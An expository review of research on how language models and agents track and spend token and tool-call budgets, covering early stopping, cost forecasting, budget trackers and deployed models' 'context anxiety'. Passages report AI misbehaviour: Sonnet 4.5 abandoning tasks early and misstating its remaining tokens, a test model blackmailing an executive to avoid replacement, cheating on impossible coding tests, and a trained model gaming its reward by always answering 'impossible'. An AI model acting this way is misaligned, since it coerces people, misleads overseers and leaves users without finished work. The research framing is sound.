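The 31.8% accuracy under the 512-token cap is a generous estimate for reasoning, because when a trace ended without an answer, the researchers' software used the last number in it. Without this rule, accuracy would have been below 6%.

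Larger models lost more accuracy because they wrote longer traces. With 512 tokens, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.5% on school maths when it answered directly and 18.4% when it reasoned. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 98.0% and 87.5%. On harder problems, reasoning helped once the token budget was large enough. On competition maths, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% without reasoning and 54.8% with it at 2,048 tokens, but reasoning was slightly better at 4,096 tokens, with 71.0% compared with 68.6%.

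Natural stopping is also a sign of confidence, because a trace that ends by itself before the cap is very likely to be right. Software can detect this without reading any activations. Nie and colleagues used it to decide which problems need more work. Their system first answers directly with a cap of 256 tokens and accepts the answer if the model finishes. On school maths, 88.8% of answers finished, and 94.4% of those were right. For the rest, the model reasons for up to 512 tokens, and the system uses its answer if the trace finishes. If the cap cuts the trace off, the model reads the unfinished trace and writes an answer in a separate pass with its own limit.

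The system scored 91.4% on school maths with 204 tokens on average. Direct answers under a 512-token cap scored 93.1% with about 152 tokens, so the system wasn't worth using there. It helped on competition maths, where separate limits raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.0% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Natural stopping can be observed only once the trace is over, so it can help choose what to do next but not when to stop.

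### Who decides to stop

In most of these experiments, a program stops the reasoning based on information from the model. Zhang and colleagues use a probe to read the model's activations and software to cut the trace. ROM works the same way. The researchers trained its detector on activations they recorded by running traces from another model, QwQ, through each model they tested, and the detector still worked on the tested model's own traces. Budget forcing needs no information from the model.

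Wei and colleagues' method draws more directly on the model's own tendency to stop. They tracked the rank of the end-of-thinking token among the model's possible next tokens. The rank tended to rise sharply when the model completed its first full line of reasoning, well before the token reached the top. Their software ends the thinking when the token enters the top five or its rank follows one of three slower patterns. The method saved over 30% of tokens on average.

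A model would use such a signal itself only if its decision to stop thinking depended on its own estimate of whether the answer is right. It would then stop sooner when that estimate was high, without a separate program monitoring it, and changing the estimate inside the model would change when it stopped.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's confidence as the average probability it gives to the tokens of its current answer, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. More reasoning helped most when confidence was low and hardly at all when it was high, yet an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 95%. The study then trained four models to state their confidence as a percentage at points partway through their reasoning. The training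 used 600 maths problems and rewarded only the stated percentage, not shorter reasoning.

Afterwards, the models wrote less even when no one asked for their confidence and no program stopped them. Average output fell by 10% to 19%, depending on the model, and accuracy hardly changed. The savings carried over to science and coding questions. DEER, a method in which outside software stops the model when its confidence is high, saved more tokens but cut Nemotron's score on one set of coding problems from 44.2% to 17.4%.

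The researchers also trained two of the models on other targets, to see whether confidence itself was responsible. These are the changes in output length:

| Training target | Gemma-4-E2B | Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Confidence labels shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

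The shuffled labels show that the link between each point in a trace and its confidence matters. But predicting position gave Gemma more than half of the saving, so some of the effect in that model may come from learning about progress in general. Hosseini and colleagues did not change a model's confidence internally to see whether its stopping point moved. These models are the best candidates so far for using the signal themselves, but the training could also have shortened their reasoning in some other way.

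Using confidence to decide when to stop would still not keep a model within a token limit. On a problem it cannot solve, its confidence stays low, so it keeps reasoning until a hard cap cuts it off. To avoid this, the model also needs S and B, and it must be ready to answer with low confidence or, if it is an agent, to give up on a task it cannot complete.

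## Experiments on agents that forecast and spend a budget

An agent can give up on a hopeless task early only if it can forecast how much of its budget the rest of the task would use. This is harder than forecasting the length of one answer, because the next step may depend on what a search returns or whether a program passes its tests. Lin and colleagues tested how well five leading models make such forecasts. Other researchers tested whether agents use their budget better when shown how much is left.

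### Internal and external budgets

Lin and colleagues call the tokens an agent reads and writes its internal budget, and whatever its actions consume outside the model its external budget. If a school asks an agent to order pencils, comparing suppliers uses tokens and placing the order uses money. An external budget can have several parts, and using less of one can mean using more of another. A year's supply of pencils may cost less per pencil but fill the stock cupboard.

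Three of their four test environments have an internal budget:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- **Search-R1** asks questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench** has the agent fix real problems that programmers reported in public software projects, in at most 160 turns.

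The fourth, **Warehouse**, has an external budget. The agent runs an electronics distributor, modelled on real sales data, for about five months with limits on money, time and storage space. Because such a business has no natural pass mark, the researchers set a cash target and limits for each recorded run, chosen so that half of the runs met them.

The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-235B. All ran with reasoning off or set low and at most 800 tokens per response. The results therefore describe quick judgments, which longer reasoning might have improved.

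### Recording a run and replaying it

Each test has four steps:

1. The agent does the task with no budget limit, while software records every turn, its cost and the outcome.
2. For every turn except the last, the software shows the same model the record up to that point, the tokens used in each turn and the limit.
3. The model gives a range for the tokens it still needs, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the task can no longer succeed within the limit.
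4. The researchers compare the answer with the rest of the recorded run.

The prompt supplies S and B, so the model only has to forecast R. Lin and colleagues ask for a range at every turn because, in a pilot, single-number guesses were usually too low and a model's first guess often disagreed with its later ones.

If the run succeeded, a range from L to H scores

max(0, 1 − (H − L) / R)

provided that R lies inside it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pencil agent succeeds in four turns that use 300, 500, 400 and 800 tokens. After the second turn, R is 1,200.

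| Answer after the second turn | Contains 1,200? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,300 | yes | 1 − 300 / 1,200 = 0.75 |
| 700 to 1,100 | no | 0 |
| 600 to 1,800 | yes | 1 − 1,200 / 1,200 = 0 |
| impossible | | 0 |

The range from 600 to 1,800 is centred on R but scores 0 because it is as wide as R. This rule is harsh for agents, whose token use varies a lot between runs. If an agent's longest run on a task uses twice as many tokens as its shortest, a forecast made at the start that spans the two will score between 0 and 0.5, depending on which run the researchers recorded.

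### Forecasts that run low

The models guessed too low at every stage of a run in all twenty pairings, although Lin and colleagues elsewhere say "almost all" models did, so there may be exceptions. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the least. Within an environment, models that did worse at the task were more optimistic about finishing it, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

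At least two other things could push forecasts down. A few runs use far more tokens than the rest, so a model that forecasts the most common amount will be too low more than half the time, even if it is well informed. The wording may also matter, because the question is how many tokens the agent needs to finish within the limit. A model that thinks the task is feasible therefore has little reason to name a number above B − S, and if the recorded run went past the limit, such a forecast was bound to be too low. Lin and colleagues do not separate these effects from overconfidence.

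The models' forecasts contain more than simple arithmetic. On Warehouse, the researchers compared them with an extrapolation that assumes future turns will cost as much as past ones. If the first four of twelve turns cost $200,000, it forecasts another $400,000 for the remaining eight. The models usually forecast storage use better than the extrapolation did, especially early in a run, but the extrapolation was often as good at forecasting total spending.

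Seeing more of the run changed the models' judgments but did not reliably improve them. Gemini judged feasibility on Sokoban much better over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen got worse on SWE-bench.

### Being good at a task and forecasting its cost

The models that completed the most tasks were not always the best forecasters. This table gives the share of tasks each model completed and its hit rate, which is the share of its forecast ranges on successful runs that contained the true remaining cost.

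| Model | SWE-bench: completed | SWE-bench: hit rate | Search-R1: completed | Search-R1: hit rate | Sokoban: completed | Sokoban: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 75.8% | 23.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 71.1% | 36.5% | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 39.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 68.0% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 36.0% |
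| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

The highest hit rate was Gemini's 50.2% on Warehouse. These rates are low, but the prompt called for ranges "as tight as possible" and specified no confidence level, so narrower ranges with some misses could be a reasonable response.

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between skill and forecasting, but in different places they describe it as the correlation between task success and the hit rate, between task success and how well models judge feasibility, and between the hit rate and feasibility judgments. They also say that the comparison with task success covers 20 pairings, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15.

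Recalculated from the published figures for those 15 pairings, the correlation between task success and either measure of forecasting is about 0.45. Much of this comes from Qwen, which was the worst at all three tasks and almost always the worst at giving ranges. Without Qwen, the correlation between success and hit rate is about zero across the other 12 pairings. Twelve pairings are too few to rule out a moderate link, so the data support only the conclusion that being good at a task does not ensure that a model can forecast how much of its budget the task will use.

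### Recognising failure in time

In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget (1,500 of 2,500 tokens in Sokoban). Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

Some of this is unavoidable, since a run that will fail can look just like one that will succeed. But the models also rarely answered "impossible". When they did, they were usually right, so Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of automatically ending each run at the first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

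Those totals combine very different environments. The next table gives the range across the five models.

| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | Judgments that would wrongly end a good run |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19.4% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Sokoban | 10.8% to 48.0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7.0% to 50.7% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 41.9% to 90.9% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

Most of the savings and nearly all of the false alarms come from Warehouse. GPT-5.2 Instant has the highest total saving, 64%, but it saved 91% on Warehouse and at most 31% elsewhere. The Warehouse false-alarm rates may be too low. Their denominators match the number of judgments on all 128 runs, and half of the runs failed by design, so the rate among runs that would have succeeded could be about twice as high.

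SWE-bench gives the best evidence that the signal is useful. None of the five models raised a false alarm there, and together they would have stopped 44 of 125 failed runs early. Stopping early could save little on Search-R1 because most models finished in two to four turns.

### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a simpler version of Sokoban with one box. They first trained it on 794 examples of correct answers and then used reinforcement learning with a reward much like the score above.

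The examples alone raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn the answer format. The low starting accuracy fits this. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, and a model scoring 25.5% was probably failing to follow the format much of the time.

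The 90% figure is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to recognise a stuck puzzle, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as answering "impossible" once it has used a certain share of the tokens. Lin and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one but not with such a rule, so either explanation is possible.

Forecasting a range improved less. The share of ranges that contained the true number, called coverage, rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages of training. The typical gap between the middle of the range and the true number was 28%. It would be wrong to read 47% as a ceiling on coverage, since a model can cover more by answering more vaguely:

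| Width of the ranges in the training examples | Coverage | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of R either side | 26% | 45% |
| 100 tokens either side | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens either side | 90% | 170% |

These figures are for training on examples alone. Reinforcement learning then raised coverage for one version from 37% to 47% and nearly halved its error, but it cut another version's coverage from 53% to 13%. Reinforcement learning failed without prior training on examples, because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward on half the cases and required no forecasting.

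The models mostly learned skills specific to the task. The same training produced good forecasts on Search-R1, with 57% coverage and a typical error of 9%, but poor ones on SWE-bench, where no range contained the true number. A trained model kept only 17% to 36% of its score when moved to a different task. Merzouk and colleagues' probes for remaining length also transferred unevenly between tasks, which suggests that models forecast R partly from task-specific cues.

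### Showing an agent what is left

Lin and colleagues gave S and B to models and asked them for R. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tested whether agents work better when they can see S and B, but did not ask them to forecast anything. Its budgets are mostly in tool calls, such as searches and web pages opened.

Agents without this information hardly reacted to a bigger budget. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web browsing, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question when it was allowed 30 and 14.2 when it was allowed 100. Its accuracy rose only from 10.5% to 12.6%. Most runs ended well before either limit because the agent thought it had an answer or was stuck.

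For a search agent, the study's Budget Tracker counts queries and web pages separately. The general version of its text ends with "Make the best use of the available resources."

The tracker comes with instructions on how to spend the budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 10% and 30%, it should send one focused query, and below 10% it should hardly search. The experiments tested the budget counts and the instructions together, so the gains may come from either.

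| Task and model | Limit on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 searches, 10 pages | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 searches, 100 pages | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
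| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The gains on web questions were small, ranging from 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three question sets at a limit of 100. At a limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents because the agent searched more and opened more pages. Still, the agent with the tracker at a limit of 10 was as accurate as the agent without it at a limit of 100, and it made 40% fewer searches.

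The coding result is much stronger. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, the tracker's gain was 18.6 points with a limit of 50 calls. Both agents used about 46 calls on average, so the gain came from using them differently. One likely reason is that an agent that knows it is near the limit can finish its repair before the software stops it. The gain shrank to 7 points when the limit rose to 70, which is consistent with the tracker mainly helping agents that are about to run out.

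Models can gain more from acting on budget figures than from only seeing them. The same study introduced BATS, a system in which the model also keeps a written plan and checks each proposed answer. After each check, the model accepts the answer, carries on or starts again, depending partly on how much budget is left. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100, BATS answered 18.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, and 24.6% when it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out. The higher accuracy was expensive, at about 87 searches and $1.10 per question.

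### Leaving one subtraction to the model

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when a prompt contains everything needed to calculate the remaining budget but doesn't state it. Models answered 500 questions about people, products and other things. They could search the web for each one, paying for every search from a total budget of $10,000.

The two versions of the prompt differed in one sentence. Suppose a search costs $50, so the budget covers 200 searches, and the model has made 120. Both versions state the price, the budget, the number of questions and the searches made so far. The explicit version adds that 80 searches remain, and the implicit version leaves the model to work this out:

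(10,000 − 120 × 50) / 50 = 80

With the implicit version, all the models failed to control their spending. The explicit version helped only partly. Most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B often overspent even when a search cost more than $50.

Both versions of the prompt gave S and B, and the subtraction is easy, so the difference in results suggests that some models do not work out B − S on their own. The overspending with the explicit version has another cause. The software counted searches but did not enforce the budget, so a model could keep searching after the prompt showed that none remained. It may have ignored the number, or it may have put a good answer ahead of the budget, since its instructions were to search only when necessary and did not cover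 what to do when the budget ran out.

Staying within the limit is only part of spending a budget well. A model with 200 searches for 500 questions should save them for questions it would otherwise get wrong. The models did this badly, and the larger the budget, the further their choice of questions was from the best possible choice.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier for each open model to predict from its activations whether it would answer a question badly without help. For most models, the classifier predicted this better than the model's own statement did. When software gave the searches to the questions with the highest predicted need, the answers often improved a little. With searches for 40% of the questions, Gemma3-27B's score rose from 0.67 to 0.71, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 0.72. The comparison favours the classifier because it ranked all 500 questions before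 any searches were made, while the models had to decide on one question at a time.

Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it. The model has to decide before either happens.

### Letting software act on the counter

Software can also do the budgeting itself. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, describe a search agent that explores several lines of inquiry at once. After each step, the model scores how much progress that line has made, and software chooses which line to continue. If r is the share of the budget that remains and V is a line's score, the chance of choosing that line is proportional to

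V^(1/r)

Suppose one line scores 0.8 and another 0.4. With the whole budget left, the software picks the better line 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the software picks the better line 94% of the time. The agent therefore explores early and concentrates on its best line as the budget runs down, without the model having to track the budget.

With GPT-OSS-20B and at most 5 tool calls, the system matched the reference answer on 33.8% of questions on average. A simpler method, which runs the agent repeatedly and takes the most common answer, reached 33.4% with 20 calls. At a limit of 10 calls, the system's score fell from 38.8% to 30.9% when it chose lines without considering the budget.

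The system still needs the model to judge its own progress, and models tend to score their own work too highly. Li and colleagues therefore ask the model how much the latest step added rather than how good the whole line of steps is.

### What a counter cannot supply

A displayed counter shows an agent how much of its budget is left (B − S), but not how much more the task will need (R). Suppose two coding agents have each used 30 of 50 tool calls. One has found the fault and needs 5 more calls to correct and test it. The other has not found the right file and will need 60 more. Both see "30 used, 20 remaining" and get the same advice from the tracker for that stage, although the second agent should stop or ask for more calls.

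Lin and colleagues' models already had exact figures for S and B, so better counting would not have improved their forecasts. The tracker's success is consistent with this, because an agent can benefit a lot from knowing when it has to finish, even if it has a poor estimate of how long the full job would take.

It is also unknown whether agents would forecast as badly while they work. Lin and colleagues replayed finished runs to keep the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the task. Each answer could be up to 800 tokens long, so in a live run three long forecasts would use almost all of a 2,500-token Sokoban budget. The savings from early stopping do not appear to subtract the tokens used for forecasting.

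Replay also compares each forecast with a fixed continuation. The agent recorded its run without a limit, so R is the number of tokens it used to continue with no need to save any. An agent that planned to save tokens by skipping a check, and lowered its forecast to match, would be marked wrong if the recorded run had included the check. In a live run, a forecast can change the work that follows, and an agent could even make its forecast come true by stopping at the predicted number of tokens.

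A live test would run the same agent on the same tasks under a real limit in three versions: with no counter, with a counter, and with a counter plus a request to forecast R every few turns. The forecasts would count toward the limit. If the agent that forecasts finished more tasks than the one with only a counter, or gave up sooner on tasks it could not finish, forecasting would be worth the budget it uses. Lin and colleagues leave live forecasting to future work, although companies already give working agents limits, such as Anthropic's task budgets.

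## What happened when deployed models were told their limits

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it began showing the model a count of its remaining tokens in ordinary use. Companies that built products on the model soon reported that it sometimes hurried or stopped early, and Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour. Most of Anthropic's newer models get a count only if a developer asks for one, and a few get none.

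### A count that two models always receive

Anthropic calls the feature context awareness. Its API automatically adds the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens, to the start of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Images count towards token usage.

This line gives S as 35,000, B as 200,000 and B − S as 165,000, so the model doesn't have to subtract, which some models in Wu and colleagues' search test seemed not to do. The line doesn't include an estimate of R, the number of tokens the task still needs.

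The count goes out of date between tool calls. If the model reads that 165,000 tokens remain and then writes 12,000 tokens of reasoning before its next tool call, it has 153,000 left, but the latest figure in its text is still 165,000. It has to estimate the difference itself.

The context window also doesn't hold every token the model has used, because on these two models the API removes earlier reasoning traces once the user sends a new message. After the pencil problem, it would remove the 650 tokens of reasoning and keep only the question and the 50-token answer. A count of the tokens in the window would therefore underestimate the bill, although it is accurate for planning how to use the window.

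The count also doesn't cover any other limit. If a developer caps the output of the same request at 250 tokens, the API will still report 200,000. In an informal test of 250 calls to Sonnet 4.5, Wondering About AI's *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* found that a hidden cap of 250 tokens cut off 82% of answers, while every answer was correct when the prompt mentioned a budget of about 500. But that budget was twice the size of the cap and wasn't enforced, and each task had at most 10 runs per condition, scored by pattern matching.

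As of late November 2026, Anthropic lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as having context awareness. The list may have been longer earlier in the year, since Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a set of third-party notes, also includes Sonnet 4.6, with a stated budget of a million tokens. Anthropic has deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, which is the step before retiring it.

At launch, Anthropic wrote that context awareness "helps prevent premature task abandonment". The first detailed report from a customer described the opposite.

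### Cognition's report of context anxiety

Cognition moved Devin, its software-writing agent, to Sonnet 4.5 on the day the model came out. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported gains of 18% in planning and 12% in overall scores on Cognition's own tests. The company published a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges*, on behaviour it had not expected. According to timkellogg.me's *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a short thread about that post, Cognition had to rewrite Devin because the model tracked its own context length, summarised aggressively near the end, and kept its notes in files.

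*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the post in more detail. As Sonnet 4.5 neared its context limit, Cognition's researchers saw it start to summarise its work and make quicker decisions to finish. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though plenty of room remained. They called this behaviour "context anxiety", though they did not measure anything like a feeling.

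The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it was "very precise about these wrong estimates". For example, a model might write that 23,417 tokens remain when the true number is 60,000. This is odd because the API supplies an exact figure after each tool call. The model may have been estimating between updates, or it may have produced a plausible number without using the supplied figure, as the models that Shao and colleagues questioned seemed to do when they had no count. The precision of the estimates doesn't show which happened, because a model can write a five-digit number as easily as a round one.

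Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the tokens it had left (B − S), an error that leads an agent to abandon work that would have fitted. Lin and colleagues found that agents underestimated the tokens they still needed (R), which has the opposite effect of leading an agent to start or continue work that will not fit.

Cognition's workaround was to turn on a test version of Sonnet 4.5 with a window of a million tokens, and then have its own software stop at 200,000. Here is how the two set-ups compare after 180,000 tokens:

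| | Ordinary window | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model's window | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Limit that Cognition enforced | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Left in the model's window | 20,000 | 820,000 |
| Left before Cognition's limit | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Cognition reported that with the larger window, the model behaved normally and stopped taking shortcuts. The real limit hadn't changed, so the model seems to have responded to how much room it appeared to have. Context rot, Anthropic's term for models' tendency to lose accuracy as their context fills up, doesn't explain the change, because the context was just as full under the workaround.

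Nolan does not report how often the shortcuts occurred before and after the change, and the million-token version may have differed from the ordinary one in other ways. Still, the simplest explanation is that B mattered and that Sonnet 4.5 acted on a value for it.

Context awareness was meant to let a model plan to finish before its real limit, but the workaround also prevents this by giving the model a false B. Cognition's software therefore has to decide when to step in and summarise. Cognition said that planning token budgets now included knowing when the model would summarise by itself and when its engineers needed to intervene.

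### Why Anthropic added resets and then removed them

Anthropic's engineers ran into the same behaviour while building a harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and manages its context, for coding jobs lasting several hours. Anthropic's post about the work, which InfoQ covered in April in *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), defines context anxiety as wrapping up work too early when models approach "what they believe is their context limit".

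The usual way to keep a long job going is compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and the same agent carries on. In a context reset, the software clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps. Resets need extra software, tokens and time, and they fail if the note leaves out something the new agent needs. Anthropic used them anyway because Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was so strong that compaction alone did not give good results on long tasks.

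It is unclear why compaction falls short. Suppose software compacts the history when it reaches 160,000 tokens and the summary takes 10,000. The displayed number of remaining tokens jumps from 40,000 to 190,000, so a model that reacted only to that number should resume working normally. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction does not give the agent a clean slate. The summary of a long session may read like the record of a nearly finished job, so the model continues as if the job were almost over. Alternatively, the model may hurry just before each compaction, when the number really is low.

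The resets may have helped simply because they kept sessions short. In that earlier harness, the coding agent built one feature at a time and then handed over, so an agent may rarely have come close to its limit. Anthropic did not test the effect of short sessions separately from the effect of starting with a fresh context.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-browsing questions, whatever its compaction budget. Anthropic uses this result to show that early models were poor at choosing what to keep in a summary. That weakness would also make compaction disappointing on coding jobs, even without context anxiety.

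When Anthropic moved the harness to Claude Opus 4.5, the new model "largely removed that behavior on its own". The engineer in charge dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, calling the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight". The milder wording is probably safer because it comes from the person who describes running the builds.

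Anthropic credits the model for this improvement, but the anxiety may also have faded because Opus 4.5 wasn't shown a running count of its token usage. According to Anthropic's current list, the API doesn't give Opus 4.5 that count, though this may not have been true when Anthropic ran these builds. Adding the same usage lines to Opus 4.5's text by hand, or removing them from Sonnet 4.5's, would show how much the model and the count each contributed.

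With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic simplified the harness again by removing the rule that the agent work in sprints, one feature at a time. The coding agent then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124 in total. This shows that the model could stay coherent through a long job without having it split into small pieces. The run is not evidence that the model tracked its tokens better, since a model that ignores its limits can also work for two hours if software compacts its history.

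According to the post, every part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do by itself, and new models can make that assumption out of date. The engineer first tried cutting many parts at once, but could not match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

### How far to trust reports from working systems

The reports from Cognition and Anthropic cover sessions far longer than those in most of the controlled experiments. Both companies saw the same model finish too early, even though they used different harnesses. The behaviour was therefore probably real, but its cause is much less certain.

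None of these accounts compares Sonnet 4.5 with and without the usage lines on the same tasks, as the Budget Tracker experiments did for tool-call counts. Cognition's workaround comes closest to a control.

The models also changed too quickly to study thoroughly. Opus 4.6 came out before the engineer had finished simplifying the harness for Opus 4.5. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed the model's size and training, parts of its own harness, and probably the display, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

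Both companies were also describing products they sell. Cognition's remarks on Sonnet 4.5 accompanied a new version of Devin, and Anthropic later featured Cognition as a satisfied customer in *Working at the frontier*, a piece on how Cognition uses Claude Fable 5. A company gains little by inventing a fault in its current product or its supplier's, so the reports of context anxiety deserve more trust than the launch claim that awareness prevents early abandonment. The claim that the next model fixed the fault deserves less trust than those reports because it also advertises that model.

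An experiment could settle most of this by varying the real limit and the stated limit independently:

| | States 200,000 | States 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops at 200,000 | Ordinary window | Cognition's workaround |
| Software stops at 1,000,000 | A false shortage | Ordinary larger window |

A model that stops early because of the stated number would do so in both cells of the left-hand column, even though one of them had a million tokens available. A model that slows down because its context is full would behave the same in both columns at equal lengths.

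### A pattern of activations called "desperate"

Six months after Cognition's report, Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Sonnet 4.5 that may show what happens inside the model during the same behaviour. Researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each one. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activation pattern typical of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They could then measure how strongly any vector was active at each token of other text. Anthropic states that this does not show whether the model feels anything.

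In one of their examples, the model was deep into a coding session when it noted in its reasoning that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient with the remaining tasks. At that point, activation of the "desperate" vector rose and activation of the "happy" vector fell. The count is too high for a 200,000-token window, so it came from either a larger window or a total across several windows.

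This is an observation of a single session, and the researchers changed nothing in it. Their steering experiments used other situations:

- **Blackmail.** The model plays an email assistant that learns it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. In one scenario, adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate from 22% to 72%.
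- **Impossible coding tasks.** The model has to pass tests that no honest program can pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly added.

These results show that the vector can change what the model does under other kinds of pressure, but not that it does so when tokens run low. The blackmail scenario comes closest because the model believes it has seven minutes to act, but the limit there is time and the outcome is a threat. To connect the vector to context anxiety, researchers would have to suppress it in long coding sessions and check whether the model still wrapped up its work early.

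Some accounts conflate the two kinds of evidence. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust writes that the vector's activation in the token example prompted the model to reason about being efficient, and so guided it to a good outcome. The example shows only that the activation and the remark about efficiency occurred together. The remark could just as well have caused the activation, since the vector responds to text about pressure.

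A further question is what in the text the vector responds to. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether the evidence for emotion vectors requires a language model. It used static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Averages of these vectors could also identify emotions in text, even on new topics and when the writer was forbidden to name the emotion. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that tend to appear near "desperate", even though it never uses that word.

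The criticism is about reading emotions from text, so it applies to the token example but not to the steering results. Phrases about shortage and remaining work might activate the "desperate" vector in any story, even if the model has no estimate of its own tokens.

One of Anthropic's results is hard to explain by vocabulary. Anthropic wrote prompts in which a user reports taking some amount of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Researchers could use the same method on Sonnet 4.5's usage lines by taking one coding session, changing only the number of tokens remaining, and recording the "desperate" vector's activity at each value. If that activity rose as the number fell, the vector would be tracking the budget and not merely the surrounding words.

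### Task budgets that a developer switches on

Some of Anthropic's newer models can get a token count through task budgets, a feature in testing that developers must turn on for each request. Supported models include Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and all versions of Fable 5, but not Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5. The smallest budget allowed is 20,000 tokens.

Anthropic designed the budget to cover the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer in response to one user message. The API inserts a countdown that updates as the model writes and as it reads tool results, so the figure should go out of date less than Sonnet 4.5's does.

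In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to check a software project for security problems, with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The task takes three requests.

| Request | New tokens | Counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool results, then 4,000 of reasoning and a second tool call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool results, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

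The developer's program has to resend the whole conversation with each request, so it sends about 20,800 tokens in all. The budget counts each token only once, when the model first reads or writes it. If it counted every resent token, each new step would use more of the budget than the last, even if the model did the same amount of work.

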